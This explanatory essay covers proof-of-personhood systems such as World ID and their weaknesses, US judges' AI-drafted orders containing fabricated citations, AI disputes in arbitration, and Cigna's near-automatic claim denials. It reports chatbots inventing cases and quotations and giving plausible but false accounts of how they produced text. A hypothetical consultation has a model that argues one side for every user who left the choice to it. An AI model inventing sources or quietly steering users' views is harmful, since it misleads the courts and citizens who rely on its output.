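Banning a cheat from a survey panel achieves little if the same person can open another account the next day. Computer security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person or organisation runs many accounts that look like different people. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. Adler and colleagues cite a count of nearly 18 million comments submitted by bots.

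Websites usually limit extra accounts by asking for a phone number, a credit card or the solution to a visual puzzle. But people can get virtual phone numbers and cards, and AI systems now solve the puzzles. Proof of personhood lets sites limit accounts per person instead. The best-known such system is World ID, formerly Worldcoin. It comes from Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded with Alex Blania in 2019.

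Some voting rules fail completely without such a limit. A copy of World's older white paper, kept online by WorldDAO, gives the example of quadratic voting, in which *n* votes on one question cost *n*² credits. Someone with 100 credits can buy ten votes with one account, but could buy 100 votes by spreading the credits over 100 accounts.

### Enrolling at an Orb

To get the strongest form of World ID, a person visits an Orb, a sphere containing cameras and other sensors. The Orb checks that a live human is present and photographs the face and both irises. It digitally signs its output so that nobody can substitute a picture from an ordinary camera. According to Dock, a digital-identity company, World chose irises because they contain a lot of distinguishing detail and, unlike fingerprints, don't leave traces everywhere.

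Software then turns each iris into an iris code of 12,800 ones and zeros, along with a mask that marks any bits hidden by eyelashes. To compare two codes, the system calculates

distance = usable bits that differ / usable bits

If 10,000 bits are usable and 2,000 of them differ, the distance is 0.2. Two random codes would differ on about half their bits, while two codes from photographs of the same eye should differ on far fewer. The system treats any distance below a set threshold as a match and refuses to enrol the person again.

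*Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system checks both eyes and tries each code in 31 slightly different rotations. With 18 million people enrolled, each newcomer requires about 1.1 billion comparisons, which the researchers' three groups of eight graphics processors could do in about a quarter of a second.

The number of comparisons also makes accuracy harder to maintain as the system grows. If the chance of wrongly matching two people is *f*, a newcomer compared with *N* people has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* chance of being falsely rejected. If *f* is one in a billion, the system would turn away 1.8% of honest newcomers with 18 million people enrolled, and 63% with a billion enrolled.

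A duplicate check can also miss a match and let someone enrol twice. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested such a check on face images and found that people who changed their appearance got past it in 1.8% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who could make 50 would have about a 60% chance of getting a second credential, so limiting retries matters. Irises should be harder to disguise than faces.

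A person might also start two enrolments at once. Both searches would correctly find no match, because neither iris code would be in the database yet. Wang and colleagues prevent this double enrolment by cancelling any enrolment if the database has changed since its search. They demonstrated the flaw on a model of another system, not on World ID.

### Keeping the iris codes private

A database of iris codes would attract thieves, and people can't replace their eyes after a leak. Bloemen and colleagues therefore split each code among three parties using secure multiparty computation, which lets the parties compute on data that none of them can read alone.

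One way to split a number is to hide it as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The three parties get the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, where the heights are 10, 13 and 16. No party can work out the secret from its own point, because lines with any starting height could pass through it, but any two parties could find the line by combining their points. The parties can add and multiply numbers split this way without reassembling them, and at the end they learn only whether the newcomer's iris matched one in the database.

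The protection depends on the three parties following the rules and not pooling their shares. Two of them could together reconstruct the codes.

### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

After enrolment, the person's phone holds a credential and a secret key. In simplified form, joining a forum that allows one account per human works like this:

1. The forum sends the phone its own identifier and the name of the action, such as "open an account".
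2. The phone feeds these and the secret key into a hash function, which turns them into a random-looking number that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. This number is called a nullifier.
3. The phone sends the forum the nullifier, along with a proof that a valid credential produced it.
4. The forum checks the proof and searches its list of past nullifiers. If the number is new, the forum opens the account. If it is already there, the same credential has opened one before.

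World ID's *world_id_primitives* documentation defines a nullifier as an identifier that lets sites detect duplicate actions without learning who the user is. Different sites have different site identifiers, so a person's nullifiers on two sites are unrelated numbers, and the sites can't match their records by comparing them.

The proof in step 3 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind friend doubts that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls, chooses at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours is right every time, while someone guessing has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend is eventually convinced but still doesn't know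 which ball is red. The phone's proof uses algebra instead of repeated questions, and the forum similarly learns that a valid credential exists without learning whose it is.

World rebuilt the system in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that World replaced a credential tied to one device with an account that works on several, and made nullifiers single-use so that a person's activity is harder to link across sites.

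Adler and colleagues caution that this kind of privacy covers only the credential. A site can still recognise someone by their browser, and two sites can compare email addresses.

### Selfie, document or iris

Some people use World ID without having visited an Orb. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, people can verify themselves at three levels, and each company decides which level to require.

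- **Selfie:** The user takes a picture with their phone, and software checks that a live face is in front of the camera. This is the easiest level to complete, but AI systems can produce convincing faces.
- **Document:** The user submits an official identity document, such as a passport with a chip. This is stronger evidence of a real person, but someone with two nationalities may have two passports.
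- **Iris:** The user visits an Orb, which provides the check against everyone already enrolled.

In older developer guidance, Worldcoin recommended requiring an Orb wherever users could profit from opening extra accounts, such as by collecting a signup bonus. World released its identity app in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but what it calls Proof of Human still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). A site that reports using World ID may therefore not have verified that each account belongs to a different person.

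Biometric Update reports that about 18 million people had enrolled their irises by April 2026, three times as many as in July 2024, and that they had used their credentials 150 million times, an average of about eight uses per person. Those enrolled made up roughly 0.2% of the world's population, and only about 1.1 million of them were in North America.

### Zoom, Tinder and other customers

Tinder has extended a Japanese pilot of World ID to the United States, where users can show that a real person is behind a profile. DocuSign, which handles electronic signatures, is testing World ID to confirm that a human signed. Musicians can use Concert Kit to reserve tickets for verified people. The rapper Anderson .Paak set aside 1,000 tickets this way, and the system reportedly blocked more than 100,000 attempts by bots (Birchall, 2026, *How to save the internet*).

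The Zoom version, available to businesses since October 2026, also checks that the person on the call is the one who enrolled. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next* (Torpey, 2026) describes how it compares three images: the face that the Orb photographed, a new selfie and frames from the video call. If they match, a "Human" badge appears beside the participant. This is a sensible defence against deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of a real person's face or voice. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call on which everyone else was a deepfake. A fraudster using a deepfake of an executive would fail the comparison, because the Orb would have photographed the fraudster's real face.

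By default, however, one check keeps the badge active for 24 hours, and employers can extend this to 30 days, so the badge may rest on a match from an earlier day. Even a fresh match doesn't show whether the person on the call is reading a chatbot's answers aloud.

World has also announced tools for banks. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes them as combining liveness checks, credentials and verification of AI agents. No bank had publicly signed up when the tools launched. Some of the first financial firms to work on the Zoom product, or their crypto arms, had bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is not entirely independent evidence of demand.

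### Regulators and critics

Several governments have objected to how World collects biometric data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had gathered there. The Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order that October. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project.

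The European restrictions were temporary, according to Birchall, and Orbs now operate in the United Kingdom and Germany, among other countries. Time is less likely to resolve the findings in Kenya and the Philippines, because both concerned consent. World had given people its cryptocurrency for enrolling, which the Kenyan court considered an inducement and the Philippine commission considered undue influence. Annett, Keagle and Giordano also describe the token as a reward for being scanned. It has lost about 95% of its peak value, so it is presumably a weaker inducement now.

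On privacy, World says that the Orb destroys its photographs after sending an encrypted copy to the user's phone, and that outsiders can inspect much of its software. Trevor Traina, the company's chief business officer, told Birchall that he detests the word "scan" because the Orb takes a photo. But the system still has to keep the divided iris codes derived from the photos so that it can recognise someone who tries to enrol again. Dividing the codes makes a leak much less likely, though users have to trust that the parties holding the shares are independent.

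Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* criticises concentrating so much control in one project with a Silicon Valley billionaire behind it. World replies that influence is already concentrated among people who can afford bots and purchased accounts, and that limiting participation to one per human spreads it more evenly. Traina says the protocol should eventually belong to everyone. World is right about bots, but its reply does not address the operator's power. Adler and colleagues warn that any issuer might secretly create credentials for itself. Sites see only unrelated nullifiers, so they would struggle to tell 10,000 invented people from 10,000 real ones.

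Critics also object to Altman's two roles, since OpenAI makes some of the tools that create demand for World ID. This is a reason to want independent audits, but it doesn't affect whether the mathematics works.

Requiring people to visit an Orb also excludes those who live far from one or refuse to have their eyes photographed. World is adding Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles so that most residents are within about ten minutes of one, but this won't help people in rural areas. World points out that requiring documents excludes people too. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reports the company's claim that over half the world's population lacks an identity document that software can verify. It is probably best for a site to accept several kinds of credential, as long as it can tolerate some people holding more than one.

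### Other ways to establish that people are distinct

Governments already keep identity records, so they could issue an anonymous credential to everyone with a tax number or passport. British Columbia issues a similar credential. Phil Windley, an identity specialist discussed in Biometric Update, argues that digital identity needs a publicly governed foundation, with clear rules about who can revoke a credential and what happens when the system fails.

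In vouching networks such as BrightID, members confirm that they know each other, and software looks for groups of accounts that have many links among themselves but few to anyone else. Idena's members solve picture puzzles online at the same time, so one person can't easily take several tests. The puzzles are supposed to be easy for humans and hard for software, but that assumption is much less safe now than when Idena launched. In a pseudonym party, which is an older idea, everyone attends a physical event at the same time, which an AI system can't do.

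| Design | Relies on | A way to get extra credentials | People it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| World ID at an Orb | Differences between irises | Fool the iris check, or control the issuer | People far from an Orb |
| Government documents | Official records | Use a forged document or a second passport | About 850 million people without official identification |
| BrightID | Personal connections | Persuade friends to vouch for invented people | People who know few members |
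| Idena | Simultaneous puzzles | Have AI systems take the extra tests | People unavailable at the set time |

The alternatives to iris scans and documents have stayed small. Adler and colleagues put Idena at several thousand members in 2022, and Proof of Humanity at about 17,000.

### The personhood credentials proposal

Adler and colleagues' 2024 proposal sets out two requirements that any of these designs could try to meet, without favouring one design. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and use expiry dates or repeated checks to reduce theft and transfer. People must also be able to use the credential without anyone linking their activity across sites, even if the sites and the issuer work together.

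The limit applies to each issuer separately. If a forum accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could open up to five accounts, which is still far fewer than the thousands a bot operator might want. Having several issuers would let people choose one they trust, and no single organisation could shut someone out of the internet. A forum that bans a user could also stop that person from repeatedly returning under new names, without learning who they are.

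The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person as humans or break modern cryptography. It also acknowledges several limits. The credential won't stop one person from lying through one account, and criminals may steal or buy credentials. Others may dismiss what people without a credential write. Hostile governments could deny credentials to dissidents.

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) aim to prove that a participant is reputable as well as real and unique. A reputation may make people more reluctant to lend out an account, but it doesn't show how the account holder produced a particular message.

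### Rented credentials and paid verifiers

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that World ID's guarantee holds only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential and AI agents can't generate it. Even a very good enrolment check can't control what people do with their phones afterwards.

A simple sale is fairly easy to discourage. World's Face Auth compares a new selfie with the face photographed at the Orb, so a buyer who has only the phone would fail the check on any site that required it. Credentials that expire are also worth less to a buyer. If the original owner can easily cancel and replace a credential, the buyer may lose it soon after paying. But Adler and colleagues point out that replacement must not be so easy that people end up with two working credentials.

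Renting is harder to prevent because the owner stays involved. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify an account and then hand it over to an AI system. Bots already pass visual puzzles to human workers in a similar way, for a fraction of a cent each. A group of paid verifiers could keep their own phones and look into the camera whenever a customer needs them, so every check would correctly find the enrolled person present.

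The two requirements of the 2024 proposal conflict here. An issuer that could see 500 people approve accounts on the same ten sites within the same hour would suspect a paid group, but unlinkability is designed to hide that pattern. Each site can still look for suspicious behaviour among its own users, such as an account that is active at all hours.

Proof of personhood makes cheating more expensive. If verified people charged $5 per approval, 1,000 fake supporters would cost $5,000. Without it, a bot operator could create them for very little. The added cost would deter someone trying to fill a forum with advertisements, but it would be a trivial expense for a company with millions of dollars at stake in a public decision.

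An online voting system can count each person only once and still be a poor system if vote buyers can check how people voted. In a polling booth, voters are alone and can't prove how they voted, so a buyer has to take their word for it. At home, the buyer can watch the screen. If the organisers also publish each vote beside its nullifier, a voter could reveal their secret key to the buyer, who could then recalculate the nullifier and confirm the vote.

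### AgentKit: a human behind the agent

In 2026 World launched AgentKit, an official way for verified humans to delegate their World ID to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking tickets. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that the company calls the result a "human-backed agent". The agent can prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who that is. World first released AgentKit as a toolkit for developers and later opened it to individuals, according to Unchained.

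One person can register many agents under the same ID, as Quartz explains, but sites can apply their limits to the person. If a concert allows two tickets per human, someone with 100 agents still gets two. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World engineer says that without such limits, agents that can pay for things themselves could monopolise scarce goods.

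This arrangement works well for tickets, because it doesn't matter whether the buyer or a program clicked the button. It also gives honest users less reason to disguise an agent as themselves. On a dating site or in a debate, the other participants may care a lot about who is replying, and a site that requires a human to write the replies needs to check for more than human backing. It could refuse registered agents and require frequent face checks, but a person could pass the checks and then paste in what their agent wrote.

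### A consultation with one reply per person

Adler and colleagues recommend personhood credentials for public consultations, among other uses. If each credential had allowed only one comment, whoever sent the FCC nearly 18 million comments would have needed about as many people as World has enrolled worldwide.

Suppose a city asks whether to close its main shopping street to cars and accepts one reply per verified person. It receives 10,000 letters, each with a valid proof and a new nullifier, even though the same language model wrote all of them.

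Of the 10,000 people, 4,000 had made up their minds and told the model which side to argue, splitting evenly for and against the closure. The other 6,000 didn't specify a side when they told the model to answer the consultation, and it supported the closure every time.

| | For closure | Against |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose a side | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| People who left it to the model | 6,000 | 0 |
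| What the city counts | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The city sees four-to-one support, although the people who considered the question were evenly divided. Everyone obeyed the one-reply rule. A text detector would not help, because it would probably flag the 4,000 letters that express someone's decision as readily as the 6,000 that don't. A watermark would appear in both groups, and a face check would show only that each person was holding their phone when they sent the letter.

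Payment could distort the result without any delegation. If residents were split 5,100 to 4,900 in favour, an opponent could reverse the majority for $1,500 by paying 300 verified people $5 each to object. Those people might not live in the city. World ID doesn't establish where someone lives, so the city would need a second credential to check.

The city could reduce the damage by measuring public support separately from considering the arguments. Officials would read the letters to find arguments they hadn't considered, giving each the same weight whether it appeared once or 6,000 times. They could measure support with a short form that asks people to choose a side themselves. Some people would still let an assistant fill it in, but those who had only wanted help with the writing would record their own choice.

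Officials could also interview a random sample of respondents. If 120 out of 200 couldn't say which side their letter took, the city could estimate that 53–67% of all respondents couldn't either. The city would have to ask for contact details to arrange the interviews, so respondents would give up some of the anonymity that the credential was supposed to protect.

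## US court orders: a judge's signature on AI-drafted text

A personhood credential shows that a real human is behind an account. A federal judge doesn't need one because the judge's name and appointment are public, but outsiders can't see how much thought the judge gave an order before the court issued it. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that were full of errors. Both later admitted that junior staff had used AI chatbots while preparing the orders.

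### The two orders

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a district judge in New Jersey, declined to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the pharmaceutical company CorMedix. Three weeks later Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, sent the court a list of errors in the opinion. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the opinion attributed inaccurate quotations to the defendants, cited decisions for passages they did not contain, and misstated the outcomes of other lawsuits, presenting dismissals as decisions to let the cases proceed.

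Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, although the company had not asked for reconsideration (the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*). Lichtman's letter did not mention AI. Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again declined to dismiss the case (Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*).

On 20 July Henry Wingate, a district judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law banning diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers noticed that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the order also cited a case that does not exist. Wingate replaced the order with a backdated version, removed the original from the public docket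 and called the mistakes "clerical".

The judges explained themselves only after Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them in October. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone, and against chambers policy. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Both judges wrote that the court had posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks. Neither explained how an unchecked draft went out in his name or said whether he had read it.

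The two letters share several sentences almost word for word, so at least one of the judges signed text that someone else wrote. This is normal in both official correspondence and court opinions.

### What the signature certifies

In the ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, describes the usual practice. Most judges discuss each issue with a law clerk, who then writes a first draft knowing how the judge wants to rule. The judge reviews the draft and often edits it extensively. Scheindlin says that busy trial judges could not write every first draft themselves.

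A judge's signature therefore commits the judge to the outcome and the stated reasons, but does not certify who wrote the text. Wingate accepted in his letter that it was his job to ensure the veracity of the cases his orders cite.

Lawyers make more specific promises than judges do when they sign. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing affirms, among other things, that it has a proper legal basis, and a judge can punish the lawyer if it does not. In April 2026 a federal court in California sanctioned a partner who had not read a brief that an associate prepared with an AI research tool, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Rule 11 does not cover a judge who issues a clerk's draft without reading it. The visible consequences for Neals and Wingate were questions from a senator and bad publicity.

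### When the drafter is a model

Comparing a chatbot to a clerk is useful when a judge is deciding what to do with a draft, but not when the judge wants to know where the draft came from.

A judge who doubts a paragraph in a draft order can ask the clerk who wrote it which cases they considered and why they rejected some of them. The clerk may misremember, but they did some research. A chatbot will also generate a plausible answer, but it may not match how the chatbot produced the paragraph. If the clerk pasted the paragraph from a chatbot, they never had reasons for it that they could give the judge.

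Clerks must also keep the court's secrets, and they can lose their jobs and reputations. Neals and Wingate both wrote that they had taken action over the staff member's conduct, and the intern had also broken the law school's rules. Nobody can discipline a chatbot, so the penalty falls on the person who relied on it.

Whether the judge can reconstruct the reasons depends largely on when the judge decided. In the practice Scheindlin describes, the judge has a view before the draft exists and can compare the two. If a model drafts first, the judge may adopt its fluent argument without having formed their own, and the published order would look the same.

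Hidden use also misdirects the judge's review, because a judge who doesn't know that a chatbot was involved will keep looking for a clerk's mistakes. Scheindlin had never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case name or a quotation, so a judge reading a clerk's draft had good reason to check whether a case supported the point but little reason to check that it existed.

### Fewer errors, fewer discoveries

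The lawyers in both cases found errors but did not detect the use of AI. Journalists and a senator then suspected it because chatbots are known for inventing quotations, and the judges' admissions confirmed it. As with Engineer A's design plans, outsiders would have had no reason to ask about AI if the work had been accurate.

Suppose an AI-drafted order cites 20 cases and each citation independently has a 5% chance of being false. The chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.1% per citation, the chance falls to 2%. If hidden use then rose tenfold, from 1,000 orders to 10,000, the number discovered through false citations would still fall from about 640 to about 200, even if lawyers noticed every one.

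*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of federal judges in December 2025. One judge described a clerk who had asked an AI system for a legal memo and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. But the judges used AI built into legal databases more than general chatbots. Such products can reduce fake citations more easily than they can prevent wrong summaries of real cases, as Jaitley and colleagues point out, and someone has to read a case to notice that its summary is wrong.

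### What the courts changed

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This should stop invented cases, because staff won't find them in Westlaw. Printing the cases would not have caught the wrong parties or the misquoted state law in the July order, so the second clerk still has to check the draft against the statute and the court file.

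Neals issued a written ban on using generative AI to research or draft opinions. He had already told staff this orally, but the intern used ChatGPT anyway. He also acknowledged that ordinary research tools, including his own citation checker, now have AI features that users can't avoid. Other judges and law professors argued that courts would gain more by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

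These checks make rulings more reliable, which matters most to the people bound by them. They also remove the kind of evidence that exposed the two orders, so a clerk who used AI despite the ban but verified every citation would leave no sign of it.

The judiciary as a whole had little guidance when the orders came out. A task force sent interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised it in a letter to Grassley:

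- It cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases.
- It recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions.
- It recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces, and reminds them that they are accountable for the work.
- It asks users to consider whether to disclose AI use, and to whom.

These are suggestions, and the last one leaves the choice to the person with the most to lose from disclosure. When he released the judges' letters, Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies (the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*).

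More than a year later, the guidance was still interim and the judiciary had not published it. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the task force, said in September 2026 that it had identified over 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, with more to come within a year (Reuters). A separate effort to write court rules for AI has stalled and may be shelved, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Meanwhile, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy (Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). New York's state courts have a firmer policy, which binds all judges and staff and limits them to approved tools (Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*).

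Policies on AI vary from judge to judge. Of the judges who told Jaitley and colleagues about their chambers policy, 20% formally banned AI, 33% permitted it and 24% had no official policy. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22% did so weekly or daily. Only two of 110 said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions.

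Those last figures are probably too low. Only 112 of the 502 judges responded, and the survey went out weeks after the two judges' letters became public. Fifteen judges said in one answer that they used AI tools and in another that they didn't use AI in their work. Some judges did not know what their staff used. Even without these problems, two in 110 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, or roughly 100 of the 1,738 judges in the survey population.

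### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

In January 2025, a consumer named John LaPaglia lost antitrust claims against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. The claims were decided by an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties agree to use instead of a court. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, partly because the arbitrator had allegedly "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

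The evidence that the arbitrator had used AI to draft the award was thin. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club and had wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos. The 29-page award came 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and New Year. That is about two pages a day, which is quick but feasible for someone who had just sat through a ten-day hearing.

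LaPaglia also pointed to uncited statements that had not come up in the hearing, including one about horror elements on the gaming platform Roblox. These suggest that the arbitrator looked beyond the evidence, but they could have come from a web search or his own memory, and Roblox does host user-made horror games. A law clerk for LaPaglia's side had also asked ChatGPT whether AI wrote the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT said the wording suggested it had. Asking ChatGPT is no better a test than asking Claude about a short story, as *Granta* did.

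Valve responded that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for submitting AI-fabricated citations. It added that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

LaPaglia's legal argument was stronger than his evidence. Section 10(a)(4) of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court cancel an award if the arbitrators "exceeded their powers", for instance by acting outside the parties' agreement. LaPaglia's agreement required a neutral arbitrator and a written, reasoned decision. He argued that handing the decision to software violated the agreement just as handing it to another person would. In 2016 a federal appeals court cancelled an award because one member of the panel was an impostor, and nobody could tell how much that person had influenced the others. Even if a court accepted the comparison, it would have to decide how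 much AI help amounts to handing over the decision.

No court has done so in this case. On 9 December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction (see The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025)). LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Act does not itself give federal courts jurisdiction, and that a court may not rely on the federal claims in the underlying dispute. That leaves jurisdiction based on the parties being from different states, which requires more than $75,000 to be at stake. The dismissal left the award in place, and Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) lists no later development.

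In April 2026 a Canadian court, the Quebec Superior Court, did reach the question when it annulled an arbitration award in a CAD 1.2 million dispute because every legal authority in it was fictitious. The court accepted that an arbitrator may use AI as they would a law clerk, but found it more likely than not that this one had delegated the decision to AI. The arbitrator told *Global Arbitration Review* that he wrote the reasoning himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities and did not check them.

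His account could be true. Invented citations are strong evidence that nobody checked them, but weaker evidence about who made the decision, especially when the award depended on whether a party had missed a 90-day deadline. Annulling the award was still reasonable, since its stated legal basis did not exist. But if an arbitrator had let a better model decide the whole case, with genuine citations, the award would probably not have been annulled.

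### Disclosure and confidentiality

If errors won't reveal AI use, courts could require decision-makers to declare it. The American Arbitration Association already tells arbitrators to disclose their tools to the parties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. A declaration would prompt lawyers to check quotations they might otherwise trust. The requirement would also make concealment a clear breach, which is easier to punish than poor judgment.

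The main objection is that judges need to think in private. They don't reveal which clerk drafted which paragraph, or what they believed before changing their minds. A list of prompts could expose that information, and losing parties would search it for grounds to appeal. But secrecy is also a reason not to use chatbots. The Quebec court relied partly on the secrecy of deliberations when it held that arbitrators must not delegate drafting to third parties, including AI tools.

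Readers would soon ignore a notice that covered every use of AI, as with AI labels on news articles, because legal databases and citation checkers now contain AI. A narrower rule could require a one-line statement when AI drafted any of the reasoning in a published order, while keeping prompts and drafts confidential. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that judges are exploring AI for jury instructions and procedural histories. A court could decide separately whether those uses need a notice.

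Judges can't disclose AI use that their staff hide from them, as Neals's intern did, so staff should have to tell the judge about any AI use. This would not compromise confidentiality. Chambers could also keep the AI output with the draft, as California police departments must, so that an official investigating a complaint could examine it privately. Withdrawn orders should stay publicly visible with a clear warning. Both judges said they had removed theirs so that nobody would rely on them, but this also made it harder for the public to see what had gone wrong.

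### What an appeal can check

An appeal can correct a flawed order even if nobody admits to using AI. Appeals judges can check whether a cited case exists, whether it supports the point and whether the conclusion follows, and a bad argument fails whether a judge, a clerk or a chatbot wrote it. For pure questions of law, appeal is a better safeguard than disclosure because appeals judges decide those questions afresh.

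But many orders never get that scrutiny. Parties normally can't immediately appeal a refusal to dismiss a case or a short-term order like Wingate's, so the practical check in both 2025 cases was an opposing lawyer who read the order closely. Many people have no lawyer. Thomas said that litigants representing themselves filed 49% of the previous year's appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Arbitration awards get even less scrutiny, since courts generally won't cancel one just because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

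Appeals also provide the weakest check where the trial judge's own judgment matters most. If two witnesses contradict each other, an appeals court will usually accept the trial judge's view of who was telling the truth, because that judge watched them testify. If the judge instead gave a model the transcript and adopted its answer, the opinion could still cite the testimony accurately and give sensible reasons, and the appeals court would defer to a finding by a system that had never seen either witness.

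## Insurance and credit decisions: laws that require human judgment

Some laws contain a human review requirement, a rule that a person must make or check a decision rather than leave it to software alone. Someone can appear to comply by approving whatever the software recommends, which from outside looks much like a judge signing a clerk's draft. The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Doctors signed its denials, and the dispute is over whether they exercised any judgment.

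### 1.2 seconds a case

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses it will cover each one for. Software compares incoming claims with the list and sends mismatches to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

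Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022. Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At a normal reading speed, 1.2 seconds is long enough to read about five words.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

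PxDx made small claims worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that Cigna had paid many of them because an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save. A rule requiring real review can therefore protect patients even if the doctor never overrules the software, because it makes small denials too expensive.

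Cigna told ProPublica that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could rely on policies that already reflected the medical literature. A doctor may indeed not need long to confirm a mismatch if a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis. But van Terheyden's case depended on his medical history, which a diagnosis code doesn't contain.

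### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, alleging that its policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd assumed their allegations were true, as judges do at that stage. He held that the policies' wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the software.

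Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms entitling them to payment. He found that three of the six patients could not pursue the remaining claims, but he let the others argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and broken California law.

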